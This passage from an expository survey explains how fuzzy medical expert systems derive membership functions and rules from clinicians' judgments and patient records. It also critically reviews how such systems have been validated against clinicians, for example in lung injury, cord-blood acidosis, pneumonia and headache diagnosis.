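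A researcher who uses direct rating assumes that the vagueness lies in one person's judgment. If a physician hesitates to call 37.8 °C a mild fever, the rating records that hesitation. In the strict form of the method, only the researcher knows the thermometer reading. A researcher who polls physicians assumes instead that the vagueness comes from differences between them. Each physician may have a sharp limit, and the degree of membership shows only that the limits differ.

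A degree of 0.6 could therefore come from ten physicians who each partly agree, or from six who say yes and four who say no. An inference engine treats the two alike. *Measurement of Membership Functions*, a review of the subject, stresses that different interpretations of a degree require different methods of eliciting it. If a system builder mixes the methods, degrees will mean different things in different rules.

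Interval estimation is usually a quicker form of polling, since one answer covers the whole scale. Pairwise comparison suits people who know nothing about fuzzy sets, but it takes many questions (45 for ten temperatures) and the answers have to be consistent. If a physician judges 38.2 °C twice as good an example as 38.6 °C, and 38.6 °C twice as good as 39 °C, but calls 38.2 °C only three times as good as 39 °C, somebody has to decide which answer to change.

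Suppose a physician can say which patients fit a word better but not by how much. Any curve that keeps the patients in the right order is then equally correct, so one could square every degree without contradicting the physician. An engine that takes the minimum would still pick the same weakest finding, but a weighted mean would change. In the earlier lung-injury example, squaring the degrees of 0.3 and 0.6 would raise the mean from 1.67 to 1.8. A system that averages or multiplies degrees therefore needs physicians to judge how much better one patient fits than another.

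Ratings may also reflect more than a judgment about a word. Lorkowski and Kreinovich analysed the usual practice of dividing a mark by the length of the scale and concluded that the result combines probability with utility, meaning how good or bad the outcomes would be. MYCIN's specialists had similarly given *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it was dangerous.

The comparative evidence does not show which method is best for clinicians. Chameau and Santamarina (1987), in *Membership Functions I*, tried four methods on 22 professors and graduate students, using technical and everyday topics, and discussed the advantages and limitations of each.

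### What clinicians mean by "moderate"

Seveso, Campagner and colleagues (2020), in *Ordinal labels in machine learning*, applied interval estimation to five words common in medical records (absent, mild, moderate, severe and extreme). They invited 97 clinicians, most of them at an Italian orthopaedic hospital, to mark the range of each word on a line from 0 to 100. Forty-two replied, and 31 remained after the researchers discarded answers that looked random. They printed six clinicians' answers as a sample, including these.

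| Clinician | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 39–55 | 56–76 |
| B | 37–58 | 61–81 |
| C | 39–61 | 63–83 |
| D | 55–93 | 60–91 |
| E | 30–53 | 54–77 |
| F | 56 only | 67 only |

At 56 on the line, four of the six clinicians would say "moderate" and two would say "severe", which gives degrees of 0.67 and 0.33. At 70 the degrees are 0.17 and 0.83. Clinicians A and E have a sharp boundary between the two words, so the gradual change comes largely from the differences among the six.

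Counting how many clinicians' intervals include each point is only one way to combine the intervals. In the version Seveso and colleagues describe, a narrow interval weighs more than a wide one, so clinician F's single point counts 1 and clinician D's 39 points count 1/39 each. At 56, F outweighs B, C and D together by almost nine to one. That seems far too much, even if precise answers arguably deserve more weight. The researchers recommended grouping neighbouring points because the raw result could be too noisy.

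Clinician D also marked "absent" as running from 23 to 58, which a doctor is unlikely to have meant. Some respondents had complained that the sliders were hard to move on a phone, so the answer may be a mistake. A group curve would include it along with the carefully chosen answers.

The team put similar questions to 1,152 laypeople. The doctors' ranges for "extreme" had average centres between about 84 and 93, and the laypeople's had average centres between 69 and 73. The two groups also differed clearly on "absent" and "severe". This is a problem for any system that uses curves from doctors to interpret patients' descriptions of their own symptoms.

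Experience also makes a difference. *How Medical Expertise Influences the Understanding of Symptom Intensities* (Bocklisch, Stephan and colleagues, 2011) compared medical students with two groups of physicians, who averaged about 5 and about 25 years of practice. The curves became sharper with experience, and they were sharper for fever than for pain. A thermometer measures fever, but no instrument provides a reading of pain for the horizontal axis, so the physician has to imagine the scale as well as divide it.

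### Tools for drawing the curves

The Vienna group faced the problem again when it replaced CADIAG-2 with MedFrame/CADIAG-IV. Heisz, Schuerz and colleagues (2001) describe the new system in *CADIAG-IV/Rheumatology* as a common store for patient data and medical knowledge, with tools for building consultation systems on top of it. In *Knowledge Acquisition in MedFrame/Cadiag*, Boegl, Leitich and colleagues (1996) proposed that physicians build up the knowledge in steps and state each relationship as precisely as they could. A rheumatologist might, for instance, first record only that raised uric acid supports gout and add the strength of that support later.

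In *Knowledge acquisition in the fuzzy knowledge representation framework of a medical consultation system* (2004), Boegl, Adlassnig and colleagues explained that they built special software because questioning specialists, already slow, became harder when the specialists had to supply something as unfamiliar as a membership function. Their Knowledge Base Builder Toolkit split the job into defining the medical concepts, specifying how to interpret a patient's data in terms of them, and writing the rules. Membership functions were part of interpreting the data, so a physician could define "increased potassium" once and then write rules in words. The developers reported that pilot studies had gone well.

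Gwo-Jen Hwang in Taiwan asked physicians for less information. In Hwang (1995), *Knowledge Acquisition for Fuzzy Expert Systems*, the expert fills in a table of diseases and findings, much like a repertory grid, with ratings from −3 ("very low") to +3 ("very high"). For each measurement, the expert gives one value that is certainly low, one that is certainly middling and one that is certainly high, and the program draws default curves through them. It calculates "very" by squaring the degree of membership, so a temperature that is high to degree 0.8 is very high to degree 0.64.

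Squaring the membership degrees to represent "very" saves the expert a great deal of work, but it means the program's designer decides what "very" means. In Adlassnig's potassium example from CADIAG-2, a value that was "increased" to degree 0.60 was "greatly increased" to degree 0. If "greatly" works like "very", squaring would have given 0.36. Hwang's program let the engineer adjust the curves on a screen afterwards, but this helps only if somebody notices that a curve is wrong.

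Asking a specialist for the whole curve doesn't prevent mistakes either. In *A fuzzy model for processing and monitoring vital signs in ICU patients*, Leite, Sizilio and colleagues (2011) report that the specialist specified every curve in their Brazilian intensive-care system directly. "Normal" mean blood pressure is a triangle that starts at 75, peaks at 105 and ends at 130. An adult with the textbook pressure of 120/80 has a mean of about 93, which is normal only to degree 0.6. "Normal" oxygen saturation peaks at 96.2% and falls to 0 at 100%, while "low" ends at 94%. A patient with a saturation of 100%, the best possible reading, belongs to neither set, and none of the system's six published rules applies.

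### Twelve intensive-care physicians in Buenos Aires

D'Negri and De Vito's study of lung injury shows the whole process, from questionnaires to rules. They surveyed all twelve attending physicians of a university hospital's intensive care unit in Buenos Aires. Their starting point was the Murray score, a standard measure of lung injury that gives 0 to 4 points to each of four variables and averages them:

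* the oxygen ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in the arterial blood divided by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes
* compliance, or how far the lungs expand for a given pressure
* PEEP, the pressure that the ventilator keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath
* the number of quarters of the chest X-ray, from none to four, in which the lung looks solid

On the first questionnaire, each physician divided the scales of the first three variables into low, medium and high, with no gaps or overlaps, so each answer had sharp boundaries. D'Negri and De Vito combined the answers into gradual ones by calculating the share of physicians who gave a value each label. If seven of the twelve called an oxygen ratio of 150 "severe", that value belonged to "severe" to degree 7/12, or 0.58. The researchers then fitted smooth curves through the points. For the X-ray, they kept Murray's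 five categories and drew a bell-shaped curve around each.

The second questionnaire listed combinations of these categories. Three variables had three categories and one had five, which makes 135 combinations, but the researchers removed the implausible ones, leaving 107. For each combination, the physicians ticked no injury (0), mild (1), moderate (2) or acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), the most severe grade (3).

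Each answer that at least one physician chose became a rule, weighted by the share of physicians who chose it. The 107 lines produced 222 rules, about two per line. No line seems to have drawn more than three different answers, so at least eight lines must have drawn three.

A patient might have an oxygen ratio of 180, a compliance of 50, a PEEP of 12 and two solid quarters on the X-ray. The researchers published their curves only as graphs, so the degrees and votes in this example are invented. Three of the twelve physicians put a ratio of 180 under "severe" and nine under "moderate". Six put a PEEP of 12 under "moderate" and six under "high". The compliance and the X-ray finding each fit one category completely. Four lines of the questionnaire then apply, and the engine multiplies the degrees of each line's conditions to get the degree of that line.

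| Oxygen ratio | PEEP | Degree of the line | Votes for moderate injury | Votes for ARDS | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Moderate | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 3 | 9 | 2.75 |
| Severe | High | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0 | 12 | 3.00 |
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 9 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Moderate | High | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 4 | 8 | 2.67 |

Weighting each average by the degree of its line gives a severity of 2.56, which rounds to 3, or ARDS. Murray's points for the same patient are 2, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 2.25, which counts as moderate. If three physicians had ticked "moderate" instead of "ARDS" on the last line, the fuzzy result would have been 2.47, and the patient would also have been graded moderate. Rounding thus brings back the kind of sharp limit that the fuzzy calculation was meant to avoid.

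### What the comparison with the Murray score measured

D'Negri and De Vito ran 18,013 generated cases through both the survey-based system and the Murray formula. The physicians did not see any of these cases.

| Survey-based grade | Murray: none | Murray: mild | Murray: moderate | Murray: ARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 18 | 656 | 282 | 6 |
| Moderate | 0 | 4,776 | 4,139 | 114 |
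| ARDS | 0 | 145 | 4,471 | 3,312 |

The survey-based system and the Murray score agreed in 45% of cases (kappa 0.157), and in another 51% the system gave a grade one level higher. Agreement was 96.5% for cases graded as ARDS on the Murray score but 11.6% for those graded as mild.

Kappa overstates the difference between the two systems, because it counts a one-grade disagreement as heavily as a three-grade one. In over 99% of cases the grades were the same or one step apart. The choice of grades also affects agreement. Murray's score has a single band for mild to moderate injury, which D'Negri and De Vito split at 1.5, relying on an earlier study. Merging the two grades in both systems raises agreement to 73% and kappa to about 0.43.

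The researchers also constructed the cases instead of sampling patients. They used the centre of each of Murray's bands and pairs of values on either side of each cut-off, then removed impossible combinations. For PEEP, 8 of the 13 values were next to a cut-off, where the two methods can most easily disagree. A real ward would have a different mix of cases, so the 45% does not predict how often the methods would agree there. For the same reason, the narrow confidence interval around kappa (0.144 to 0.170) means little, and generating more cases would narrow it further without consulting any more physicians.

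Still, the direction of the disagreement seems to be real. The researchers trained a fuzzy system to imitate the Murray formula, and it matched the formula in 86% of cases. Its errors were evenly divided between too high and too low, while the survey's disagreements were almost all in one direction. D'Negri and De Vito traced this to the weight the physicians gave to a low oxygen ratio and a bad X-ray. Murray's formula weights all four components equally, so good values can offset bad ones. A patient with 4 points for oxygen, 3 for the X-ray and none for compliance or PEEP averages 1.75, which is moderate, but a physician who looks mainly at oxygen and the X-ray would probably call that ARDS.

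The comparison measures how far the team's habits differ from a published formula. It can't show which grade is right, because neither the formula nor the survey is a confirmed diagnosis. D'Negri and De Vito suspected that another published definition, which stresses the oxygen ratio, had shaped the team's habits. They also argued that uncertainty was not an issue because they had surveyed the whole team, not a sample. That rules out sampling error, but the same twelve people might have answered differently a month later. The specialists who judged MYCIN had sometimes contradicted themselves within a single set of forms.

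### Rules that multiply and interviews that last for years

The Buenos Aires questionnaire had only 107 lines because it covered just four variables. A fifth variable with three categories would have tripled its length. In general, M variables with N terms each have N to the power M combinations, as Oladipupo (2012) points out in *A Fuzzy Association Rule Mining Expert-Driven Approach to Knowledge Acquisition*. Ten variables with three terms each have 59,049 combinations, and a physician who spent ten seconds on each would need 164 hours.

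Builders can get around this in several ways, but each loses something. CADIAG-2's rules mostly linked one finding to one disease, so their number grew only with the number of links, but such rules cannot express what findings mean in combination. Oladipupo's heart-risk system began with 108 rules covering every combination of inputs and kept the 79 that a search of past records supported, with no significant difference in its results. The discarded combinations may be rare, but doctors might most want advice on rare combinations.

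Rules can also be arranged in layers. *Cloud-Based Breast Cancer Prediction Empowered with Soft Computing Approaches* describes a system, built with specialists at an Irish hospital, that has 64, 15, 8 and 30 rules in its four layers. Ten variables with three terms each, split into groups of three, three and four, would need 162 rules: 27 + 27 + 81 for the groups and another 27 to combine their results. However, the last layer receives only a summary of each group, so no rule can account for two findings in different groups that change each other's meaning, as clouds and summer did in Clancey's umbrella problem.

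Fuzzy sets can reduce the number of rules. An earlier program for 14 diseases that cause rashes needed 47 rules, many of them variants for patients who lacked a typical sign. Without the variants, it recognised only 14 of 25 test patients. Hwang replaced all 47 rules with 14 fuzzy rules, one for each disease, and got the same results on the 25 patients, because a patient can partly match a fuzzy rule.

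The time needed depends on how much of the modelling somebody has already done. Leite and colleagues interviewed the intensive-care staff of a Brazilian hospital every week for two years. Their published example has six rules, one for each combination of three levels of blood pressure and two of oxygen saturation, but they also used the interviews to develop the rest of the monitoring system and to choose patients for checking it. D'Negri and De Vito needed only two forms from each physician, because Murray had chosen the variables 22 years earlier.

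### One answer from many physicians

Wójcik, Mezhiievska and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Fuzzy-Expert System for Assessment of the Degree of Anatomical Lesion*, a paper on coronary artery disease, acknowledge that a fuzzy model's error depends directly on the expert who compiled and adjusted it. They recommend correcting the model afterwards with a large set of cases. When no such set exists, asking a group of clinicians offers some protection against a single expert's errors.

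There are many ways to combine a group's answers, and they give different results. *A fuzzy intelligent system to assess midwives' burnout conditions* reports how researchers merged the judgments of 15 expert midwives, each expressed as a triangular fuzzy set. The merged triangle began at the lowest value any midwife gave, so one unusual answer could stretch it. The researchers used the geometric mean to represent consensus. If one expert says 0.2 and another says 0.8, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.4, though neither expert gave either value.

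Some developers get experts to agree before writing any rules. *Modeling distress in cancer patients using a fuzzy logic approach based on expert consensus* (2026) starts from weights that experts had already agreed on through the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. Negative psychological factors received a weight of 2.00, symptoms 1.50 and positive psychological factors −0.50, and the researchers derived ten rules from these weights. The −0.50 could mean that all the experts thought positive factors helped a little, or that some thought they helped a lot and others not at all, and the rules don't preserve this difference.

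D'Negri and De Vito saw it as an advantage of their method that physicians no longer had to agree on cut-offs. Their rule base records disagreement by keeping each answer as a separate rule with its share of the votes, but the engine's averaging hides it. If six physicians call a case mild and six call it ARDS, the result is moderate, which none of them chose. The patient worked through above was graded as ARDS, but the votes were 56% for ARDS and 44% for moderate injury. The engine has these figures and could show them to the doctor.

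How much the averaging matters depends on why the physicians differ. Small differences over where "moderate" begins are probably just vagueness, and a gradual curve represents them well. But the specialists who judged MYCIN's advice on a meningococcal infection disagreed about the treatment itself. Four prescribed penicillin alone and four insisted on a second drug, so averaging their positions would not produce a treatment.

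## How fuzzy diagnostic systems have been tested against clinicians

A rule base built from clinicians' combined answers can still give wrong diagnoses, so builders of fuzzy systems have been checking their systems' diagnoses since the mid-1990s. The tests have ranged from one specialist's approval to panels of experts who saw the same patients without knowing the system's answer, and some of the weakest tests have produced the highest scores.

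### One specialist's approval

Carpal tunnel syndrome is pressure on the median nerve at the wrist, which causes numbness, weakness and sometimes pain. *A Novel Fuzzy Expert System for the Identification of Severity* (Kunhimangalam, Ovallath and Joseph, 2013) describes a system built in Kerala, India, that grades its severity from eight nerve measurements and five symptoms. Specialists helped choose the inputs and shape the membership functions. The team ran the system's 75 rules on the records of 135 patients and checked the results with an expert.

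| Specialist's diagnosis | System: normal | System: mild to moderate | System: severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (36 patients) | 33 | 3 | 0 |
| Mild to moderate (56) | 2 | 53 | 1 |
| Severe (43) | 0 | 1 | 42 |

The system agreed with the specialist on 128 of the 135 patients (94.8%), with a kappa of about 0.92. The team reported 98.46%, which is 128 divided by 130 and so probably a mistake.

Even 94.8% is hard to interpret. Ovallath worked in the neurology department of the medical college that supplied the records, and the expert who checked the results may have helped build the system. As with PUFF and its physiologist, some of the agreement may come only from the program reproducing one person's habits.

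The reference diagnosis and the rules also shared their cut-offs. The team counted a delay of more than 4.4 milliseconds in the median nerve's signal to the hand muscle as one sign of the syndrome, and the fuzzy set "high" for that delay reaches full membership at 4.4 milliseconds. The team excluded patients with other nerve conditions, who would have been harder to diagnose.

A perfect score on a few cases is weak evidence of accuracy. Domínguez Hernández, Aguilar Lasserre and colleagues (2013), in *Development of an Expert System as a Diagnostic Support of Cervical Cancer*, reported "100% effectiveness" on 21 cases that the hospital had already diagnosed. A system that misdiagnosed one case in ten would still have about an 11% chance of getting all 21 right.

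Expert opinion is still a common standard for comparison. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Based on Genetics to Predict Responses to Interferon-Beta Treatment* (2026) reports that researchers sorted patients with multiple sclerosis into high, medium and low responders in three ways: by neurological opinion, with a fuzzy system, and with a standard clustering method. The fuzzy system's inputs included disability scores after one and two years, so it classified responses that had already happened, much as a neurologist would.

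### Accuracy on a public data set

In a public data set, the correct answers are recorded before anyone writes a rule. Builders of heart-disease systems often use Cleveland Clinic records, which the University of California, Irvine, makes available to researchers. Ali, Sadi and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis of heart diseases*, tested a Bangladeshi system on 260 of these records and reported that it classified 255 correctly, or 98.08%. They listed nine earlier systems with accuracies between 73.78% and 97.78% and concluded that theirs was the best.

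The system has seven inputs and 4,320 rules, one for each combination of input categories (4 × 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 3). A local medical expert supplied some of the rules, but the team adapted others from rules for the Cleveland data. The test therefore partly measured how well the system reproduced data that had already influenced its rules.

A second problem is that the Cleveland records lack three of the seven inputs: HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar), HDL and LDL (two kinds of cholesterol). The records do include total cholesterol and whether fasting blood sugar was high. Ali and colleagues do not explain where the three values came from, so it is unclear what the 98% measures. They acknowledge that they have not tested the system on enough real patients.

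### Ranking the same cases as a panel

Blood from the umbilical cord can show whether a baby ran short of oxygen during birth. The blood becomes acidic either from a brief build-up of carbon dioxide or from lactic acid, which points to a longer shortage. A group at Plymouth in England built an expert system to interpret these results, first with sharp limits and later with fuzzy sets. Garibaldi, Westgate and Ifeachor (1999) explained in *The evaluation of an expert system* that the field has no reference standard, because nobody can establish whether brain damage occurred during labour. So the group could only compare the system with respected clinicians.

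For the sharp-limit version, the group asked experienced clinicians who had not written the rules to review the full set and mark any they disagreed with. This led to one small change. It was a mild test, since a clinician can accept every rule without foreseeing how the rules will interact. The group also ran almost 1,000 invented samples through the program, and six results differed from the experts' predictions. The experts judged the program's answers more reasonable and changed their predictions. They may have been right, but agreement reached this way is not independent evidence of accuracy.

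The group tested the fuzzy version more strictly. In Garibaldi and Ifeachor (2000), *The Development of a Fuzzy Expert System*, six clinicians, two of whom had helped to write the rules, ranked 50 difficult results by how likely it was that the baby had suffered damage during labour. Ranking avoids the question of where "severe" begins. The group compared the orders using Spearman's rank correlation:

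correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n³ − n)

Here n is the number of cases. If one clinician ranks four babies 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The group also compared the rankings with the babies' Apgar scores. Staff score each baby from 0 to 10 soon after birth, based on heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour.

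| | Correlation with clinicians, 50 cases | Correlation with Apgar scores, 50 cases | Correlation with Apgar scores, 383 abnormal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.91 | 0.47 | not tested |
| Sharp rules | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Fuzzy rules after tuning | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The fuzzy rules did worse than the sharp rules the group had derived them from. The group had placed some of the curves arbitrarily and had little theory to guide the many other choices a fuzzy system requires. They then used a search program to adjust the fuzzy system until its ranking matched the clinicians' as closely as possible.

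The figure of 0.93 measures how well the search worked, because the group had tuned the system to those same 50 rankings. The Apgar scores are better evidence, because the group had not tuned the system to them and the improvement held over the 383 abnormal cases. However, Apgar scores are a rough standard, since they also depend on events before and after labour.

Later the group questioned the original experts again, wrote new fuzzy rules for the whole task, and asked four experts to rank 50 new cases.

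| Expert | Average correlation with the other three experts | Correlation with the system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.788 | 0.950 |
| B | 0.836 | 0.931 |
| C | 0.777 | 0.925 |
| D | 0.605 | 0.606 |

On average the system agreed with the four experts better than any of them agreed with the rest. But experts A, B and C had taken part in the earlier study, and D had not. The system agreed with D exactly as well as D's colleagues did, at 0.606. That figure is probably a better guide to how well the system would agree with clinicians at another hospital than the overall average of 0.853, though it rests on one person.

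The experts also chose a word for each case, such as "severe" or "mild". Agreement on these words was fairly low, both among the experts and between them and the system, even when measured with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. Clinicians can agree on which of two babies is in worse condition but use different words to describe them.

Garibaldi and colleagues thought a randomised trial would be extremely difficult. A third person would have to operate the system so that the clinicians didn't know which babies it had assessed, and the clinicians might learn from its interpretations during the trial. The group argued that a program that interprets data without recommending treatment needed only a safety test. More than 20 British hospitals installed the version with sharp limits.

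### Specialists who had no part in the system

A Spanish group separated the judges from the builders more fully. *Renoir, Pneumon-IA and Terap-IA* (Godo, López de Mántaras and colleagues, 2001) describes PNEUMON-IA, a program that estimates which organism is causing a patient's pneumonia. Doctors seldom confirm the organism, so the group again had no firm reference standard. Five specialists unconnected with the project studied the records of 76 patients and rated each possible cause in words. The researchers converted the words to numbers and measured how far apart each pair of judges' ratings were, counting the program as a judge.

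The program differed less from some specialists than those specialists differed from one another, and it was much closer to the best specialist than to the worst. It also named the most causes that nobody else mentioned, largely because it included viruses more often. The test had no confirmed diagnoses, so it could not show whether these extra causes were mistakes or useful reminders.

A double-blind trial compared the same group's RENOIR, which diagnoses rheumatic diseases, with 12 physicians of varying experience in rheumatology on 81 cases from five hospitals. Its answers were close to those of the top experts. On 32 unselected hospital patients, however, it matched the recorded diagnosis only 75% of the time. The two results are compatible, since good rheumatologists might also have disagreed with some of the recorded diagnoses.

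François, Robert and colleagues proposed a similar test for MENINGE, a system for diagnosing meningitis in children, and began by comparing agreement among experts with agreement among physicians new to practice. This is a sensible first step, because if experts agree with one another no more than beginners do, agreeing with experts is not evidence of expertise.

### The headache system of the Chinese PLA General Hospital

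Doctors diagnose migraine and tension-type headache mainly from what the patient tells them, using the criteria in the International Classification of Headache Disorders. A diagnosis of migraine, for example, requires at least five attacks, and one of tension-type headache at least ten. In *Clinical decision support system using hierarchical fuzzy diagnosis model*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) note that patients often cannot recall such details exactly. Their earlier program applied the criteria as sharp limits, but the new one uses fuzzy sets for the number, length and intensity of attacks.

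The system works in three levels. It first uses fuzzy rules to assess whether the pain fits the criteria, based on its location, quality and intensity, and on whether activity makes it worse. It then uses ordinary yes-or-no logic to check accompanying symptoms such as nausea. A final set of fuzzy rules combines both results with the number and length of attacks. For migraine, each rule outputs 2 (migraine), 1 (probable migraine, which falls short of the full criteria) or 0 (something else), and the system takes a weighted average of these outputs.

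One patient, a woman of 42, had typical migraine symptoms but had had only four attacks. The rules supported migraine to degree 0.25, probable migraine to degree 0.75 and something else to degree 0.33:

(0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.33 × 0) / (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.33) = 0.94

This is closest to 1, so the system diagnosed probable migraine, as the hospital's experts had.

The team tested the system twice. One test, a retrospective study, used the records of 325 patients from late 2018 and early 2019. Three headache experts reconfirmed each diagnosis, and a neurologist who did not know their conclusions entered the symptoms.

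In the prospective study, which ran from June 2022 to January 2023, a neurologist interviewed each of 380 patients in depth and entered their symptoms. The three experts then saw the patient and made independent diagnoses on the same day. The majority diagnosis became the reference standard. This design is much stronger than asking one collaborator to approve the results.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system identified, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system correctly classified as not having it.

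| Diagnosis | Study | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine without aura | Retrospective | 131 | 97.7% | 100% | 0.98 |
| | Prospective | 179 | 91.6% | 96.5% | 0.88 |
| Probable migraine | Retrospective | 80 | 91.3% | 98.8% | 0.92 |
| | Prospective | 62 | 85.5% | 98.1% | 0.85 |
| Tension-type headache | Retrospective | 70 | 98.6% | 100% | 0.99 |
| | Prospective | 115 | 92.2% | 95.5% | 0.87 |
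| Probable tension-type headache | Retrospective | 44 | 90.9% | 99.6% | 0.93 |
| | Prospective | 24 | 87.5% | 98.6% | 0.83 |

(Aura is a set of warning symptoms, such as flashing lights, that some people have with a migraine.)

Overall, the system matched the experts in 310 of 325 retrospective cases (95.4%) and 344 of 380 prospective ones (90.5%). The drop is modest, and the prospective figure is the better guide to how the system would perform in a clinic.

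The evidence for fuzzy sets comes only from the retrospective study, in which the older program with sharp limits agreed with the experts in 293 cases (90.2%) and the fuzzy program agreed in 17 more. More than half of those 17 were diagnoses of the two "probable" conditions, where borderline answers matter most. Yin and colleagues did not report how the older program would have done on the prospective patients, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

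They concluded that the system's diagnostic ability is very close to that of headache experts, but they did not report how often the three experts agreed with one another, which is needed to support this conclusion. If two experts typically agree on 98% of patients, a system at 90.5% is clearly worse, but if they agree on 90%, it is about as good.

Every patient had migraine without aura, tension-type headache or the probable form of one of them, so the specificity figures also measure only how well the system told these four diagnoses apart. The 98% specificity for probable migraine, for example, means that the system rarely gave that diagnosis to patients with one of the other three. The study did not test the system on cluster headache or headaches caused by another illness. The intended users are general practitioners and junior doctors, who may not draw out a patient's symptoms as well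 as a neurologist in a specialist clinic.

### Excluded patients, long lists and chance

Excluding patients from a test, as INTERNIST-1's testers had excluded cases, can raise a system's score considerably. The effect can be calculated for Mediktor, an application that questions patients about their symptoms. *A new artificial intelligence tool for assessing symptoms in patients* (Moreno Barriga, Pueyo Ferrer and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of Mediktor in the emergency department of a Spanish university hospital, where its suggestions were not shown to patients or doctors.

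Mediktor's results covered 622 of 1,015 patients. The others included patients whose final diagnosis was only a symptom or whose disease was not in Mediktor's database. The doctor's diagnosis was among the application's ten suggestions for 91.3% of the 622, or about 568 patients. Counting everyone else as a failure would lower the figure to 56% of all 1,015, but that is too strict a measure because some patients had no discharge diagnosis to compare with. Still, doctors who send a patient home with a diagnosis of "chest pain" are uncertain, and advice would be most useful for such patients.

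Measured accuracy also depends on how many of a system's suggestions are counted. The same application had the doctor's diagnosis among its first three suggestions for only 75.4% of the 622. Alder, Michel and colleagues (2014) warned in *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology* that accuracy looks too high when testers accept a diagnosis from low on the list. They counted only CADIAG-2's first five hypotheses, which roughly halves its score in the outpatient trial.

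Chance agreement can also make a system look better than it is when there are many possible answers and most of them are "no". Suppose that two judges each consider 22 possible causes of a patient's pneumonia and each suspect three, with none in common. They still agree that the other 16 are unlikely, so their raw agreement is 73%, slightly less than the 76% expected by chance. Martin-Baranera and colleagues (2000), in *Controlling for chance agreement in the validation of medical expert systems*, returned to the PNEUMON-IA and RENOIR tests to deal with this problem.

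Alder and colleagues' review covers 25 diagnostic systems in rheumatology, not all of them fuzzy. The builders had validated 19 of the 25, using anything from 32 real patients to 12,000 simulated ones. The reference standards included discharge diagnoses, the consensus of several rheumatologists, one rheumatologist's opinion and published criteria, so the reviewers could not compare the results. Only one system's results included confidence intervals.

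Only three systems, AI/RHEUM, CADIAG and RHEUMA, had been tested in a clinic independently of their developers. RHEUMA got 89% of 51 cases right in such a test. The reviewers found no article on routine use of a rheumatology system, although one group had built a later version of CADIAG into a clinic's information system. Two groups of developers had named the time needed to enter patient data as the main obstacle, and comparing diagnoses does not measure that time.

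## Rules learned from patient records and rules drafted by language models

Hospital records hold thousands of decisions that specialists have already made, often along with the patients' outcomes. From the 1980s, some builders of expert systems wrote programs that derived rules from these records, to reduce the time they needed from specialists. More recently, researchers have had language models draft rules for clinicians to check.

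### A decision tree for breast cancer

Rule induction means deriving general rules from individual cases. Lavrač and Mozetič's *Second generation knowledge acquisition methods and their application to medicine* describes a program, ASSISTANT, that does this by building a decision tree. It starts with all the cases and looks for the question whose answer best separates the outcomes. It splits the cases by the answer and repeats the search within each group. It stops when all the cases in a group have the same outcome, or when further splits would be unreliable. It can also cut back branches afterwards.

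One of the program's tasks was to predict whether breast cancer would return within five years of an operation, as it does in about 30% of patients. The program had nine facts about each of 286 patients and used four of the facts.

| Degree of malignancy | Further conditions | No recurrence | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Tumour size under 15, age under 40 | 4 | 1 |
| Below 3 | Tumour size under 15, age 40 or over | 32 | 0 |
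| Below 3 | Tumour size 15 or more | 125 | 39 |
| 3 | Fewer than 3 lymph nodes affected | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 or more lymph nodes affected | 10 | 27 |

(The published tree has the last two figures the other way round. That would mean recurrence in only 24% of the patients, so it is probably a slip.)

The first question separates a group with 20% recurrence from one with 53%. Each row of the table is a rule. The third rule is that IF the degree of malignancy is below 3 AND the tumour size is 15 or more, THEN the cancer will probably not return, which was true of 125 out of 164 patients. These counts serve as a certainty factor, and no specialist had to choose them.

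The researchers built trees from a random 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this four times. The trees were right 72% of the time on average, while five cancer specialists in Ljubljana, tested on the same patients, were right 64% of the time. Always predicting "no recurrence" would have been right about 70% of the time, so the trees were only slightly better than that and the specialists were worse. The specialists may not have been trying to maximise the share of correct predictions, since a doctor who misses a recurrence can do more harm than one who wrongly suspects it.

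ASSISTANT was also used to identify where a cancer had started, from 22 possible sites. It was right in 46% of cases, compared with 42% for cancer specialists and 32% for general internists. Lavrač and Mozetič point out that the recorded facts were not always enough to tell the outcomes apart.

Patient records are also scarce for rare conditions, so the builders of KARDIO, a system for interpreting electrocardiograms (ECGs), generated cases instead. They wrote a model of how electrical signals pass through the heart, using terms such as "regular" and "independent" rather than numbers. The model produced 2,419 combinations of rhythm disorders with 140,966 matching ECG patterns, and an induction program compressed this list from 5 megabytes to about 25 kilobytes of rules. One rule is that if no signals get from the upper to the lower chambers, the lower chambers beat regularly and independently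 of the upper ones. Cardiology textbooks describe the condition in much the same way. The method still requires expertise to get the model of the heart right.

### Fuzzy rules from records

Fuzzy systems went through a similar change. Kuncheva and Steimann (1999), in *Fuzzy diagnosis*, described two phases. In the first, experts supplied the membership functions or the designer set them by common sense. In the second, programs derived the rules and membership functions from data and tuned them, and experts took less part in the design.

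Li-Xin Wang and Jerry Mendel published a simple procedure for deriving the rules in 1992. Suppose a hospital wants to use patients' temperature and heart rate on admission to predict how long they will stay.

1. Somebody divides each scale into overlapping fuzzy sets: "normal" and "high" for temperature, "normal" and "fast" for heart rate, "short" and "long" for the stay.
2. The program takes one patient's record and finds the set that fits each value best. Patient A's temperature is high to degree 0.9, the heart rate is fast to degree 0.8, and the stay was long to degree 0.7. The record becomes a rule: IF the temperature is high AND the heart rate is fast, THEN the stay is long.
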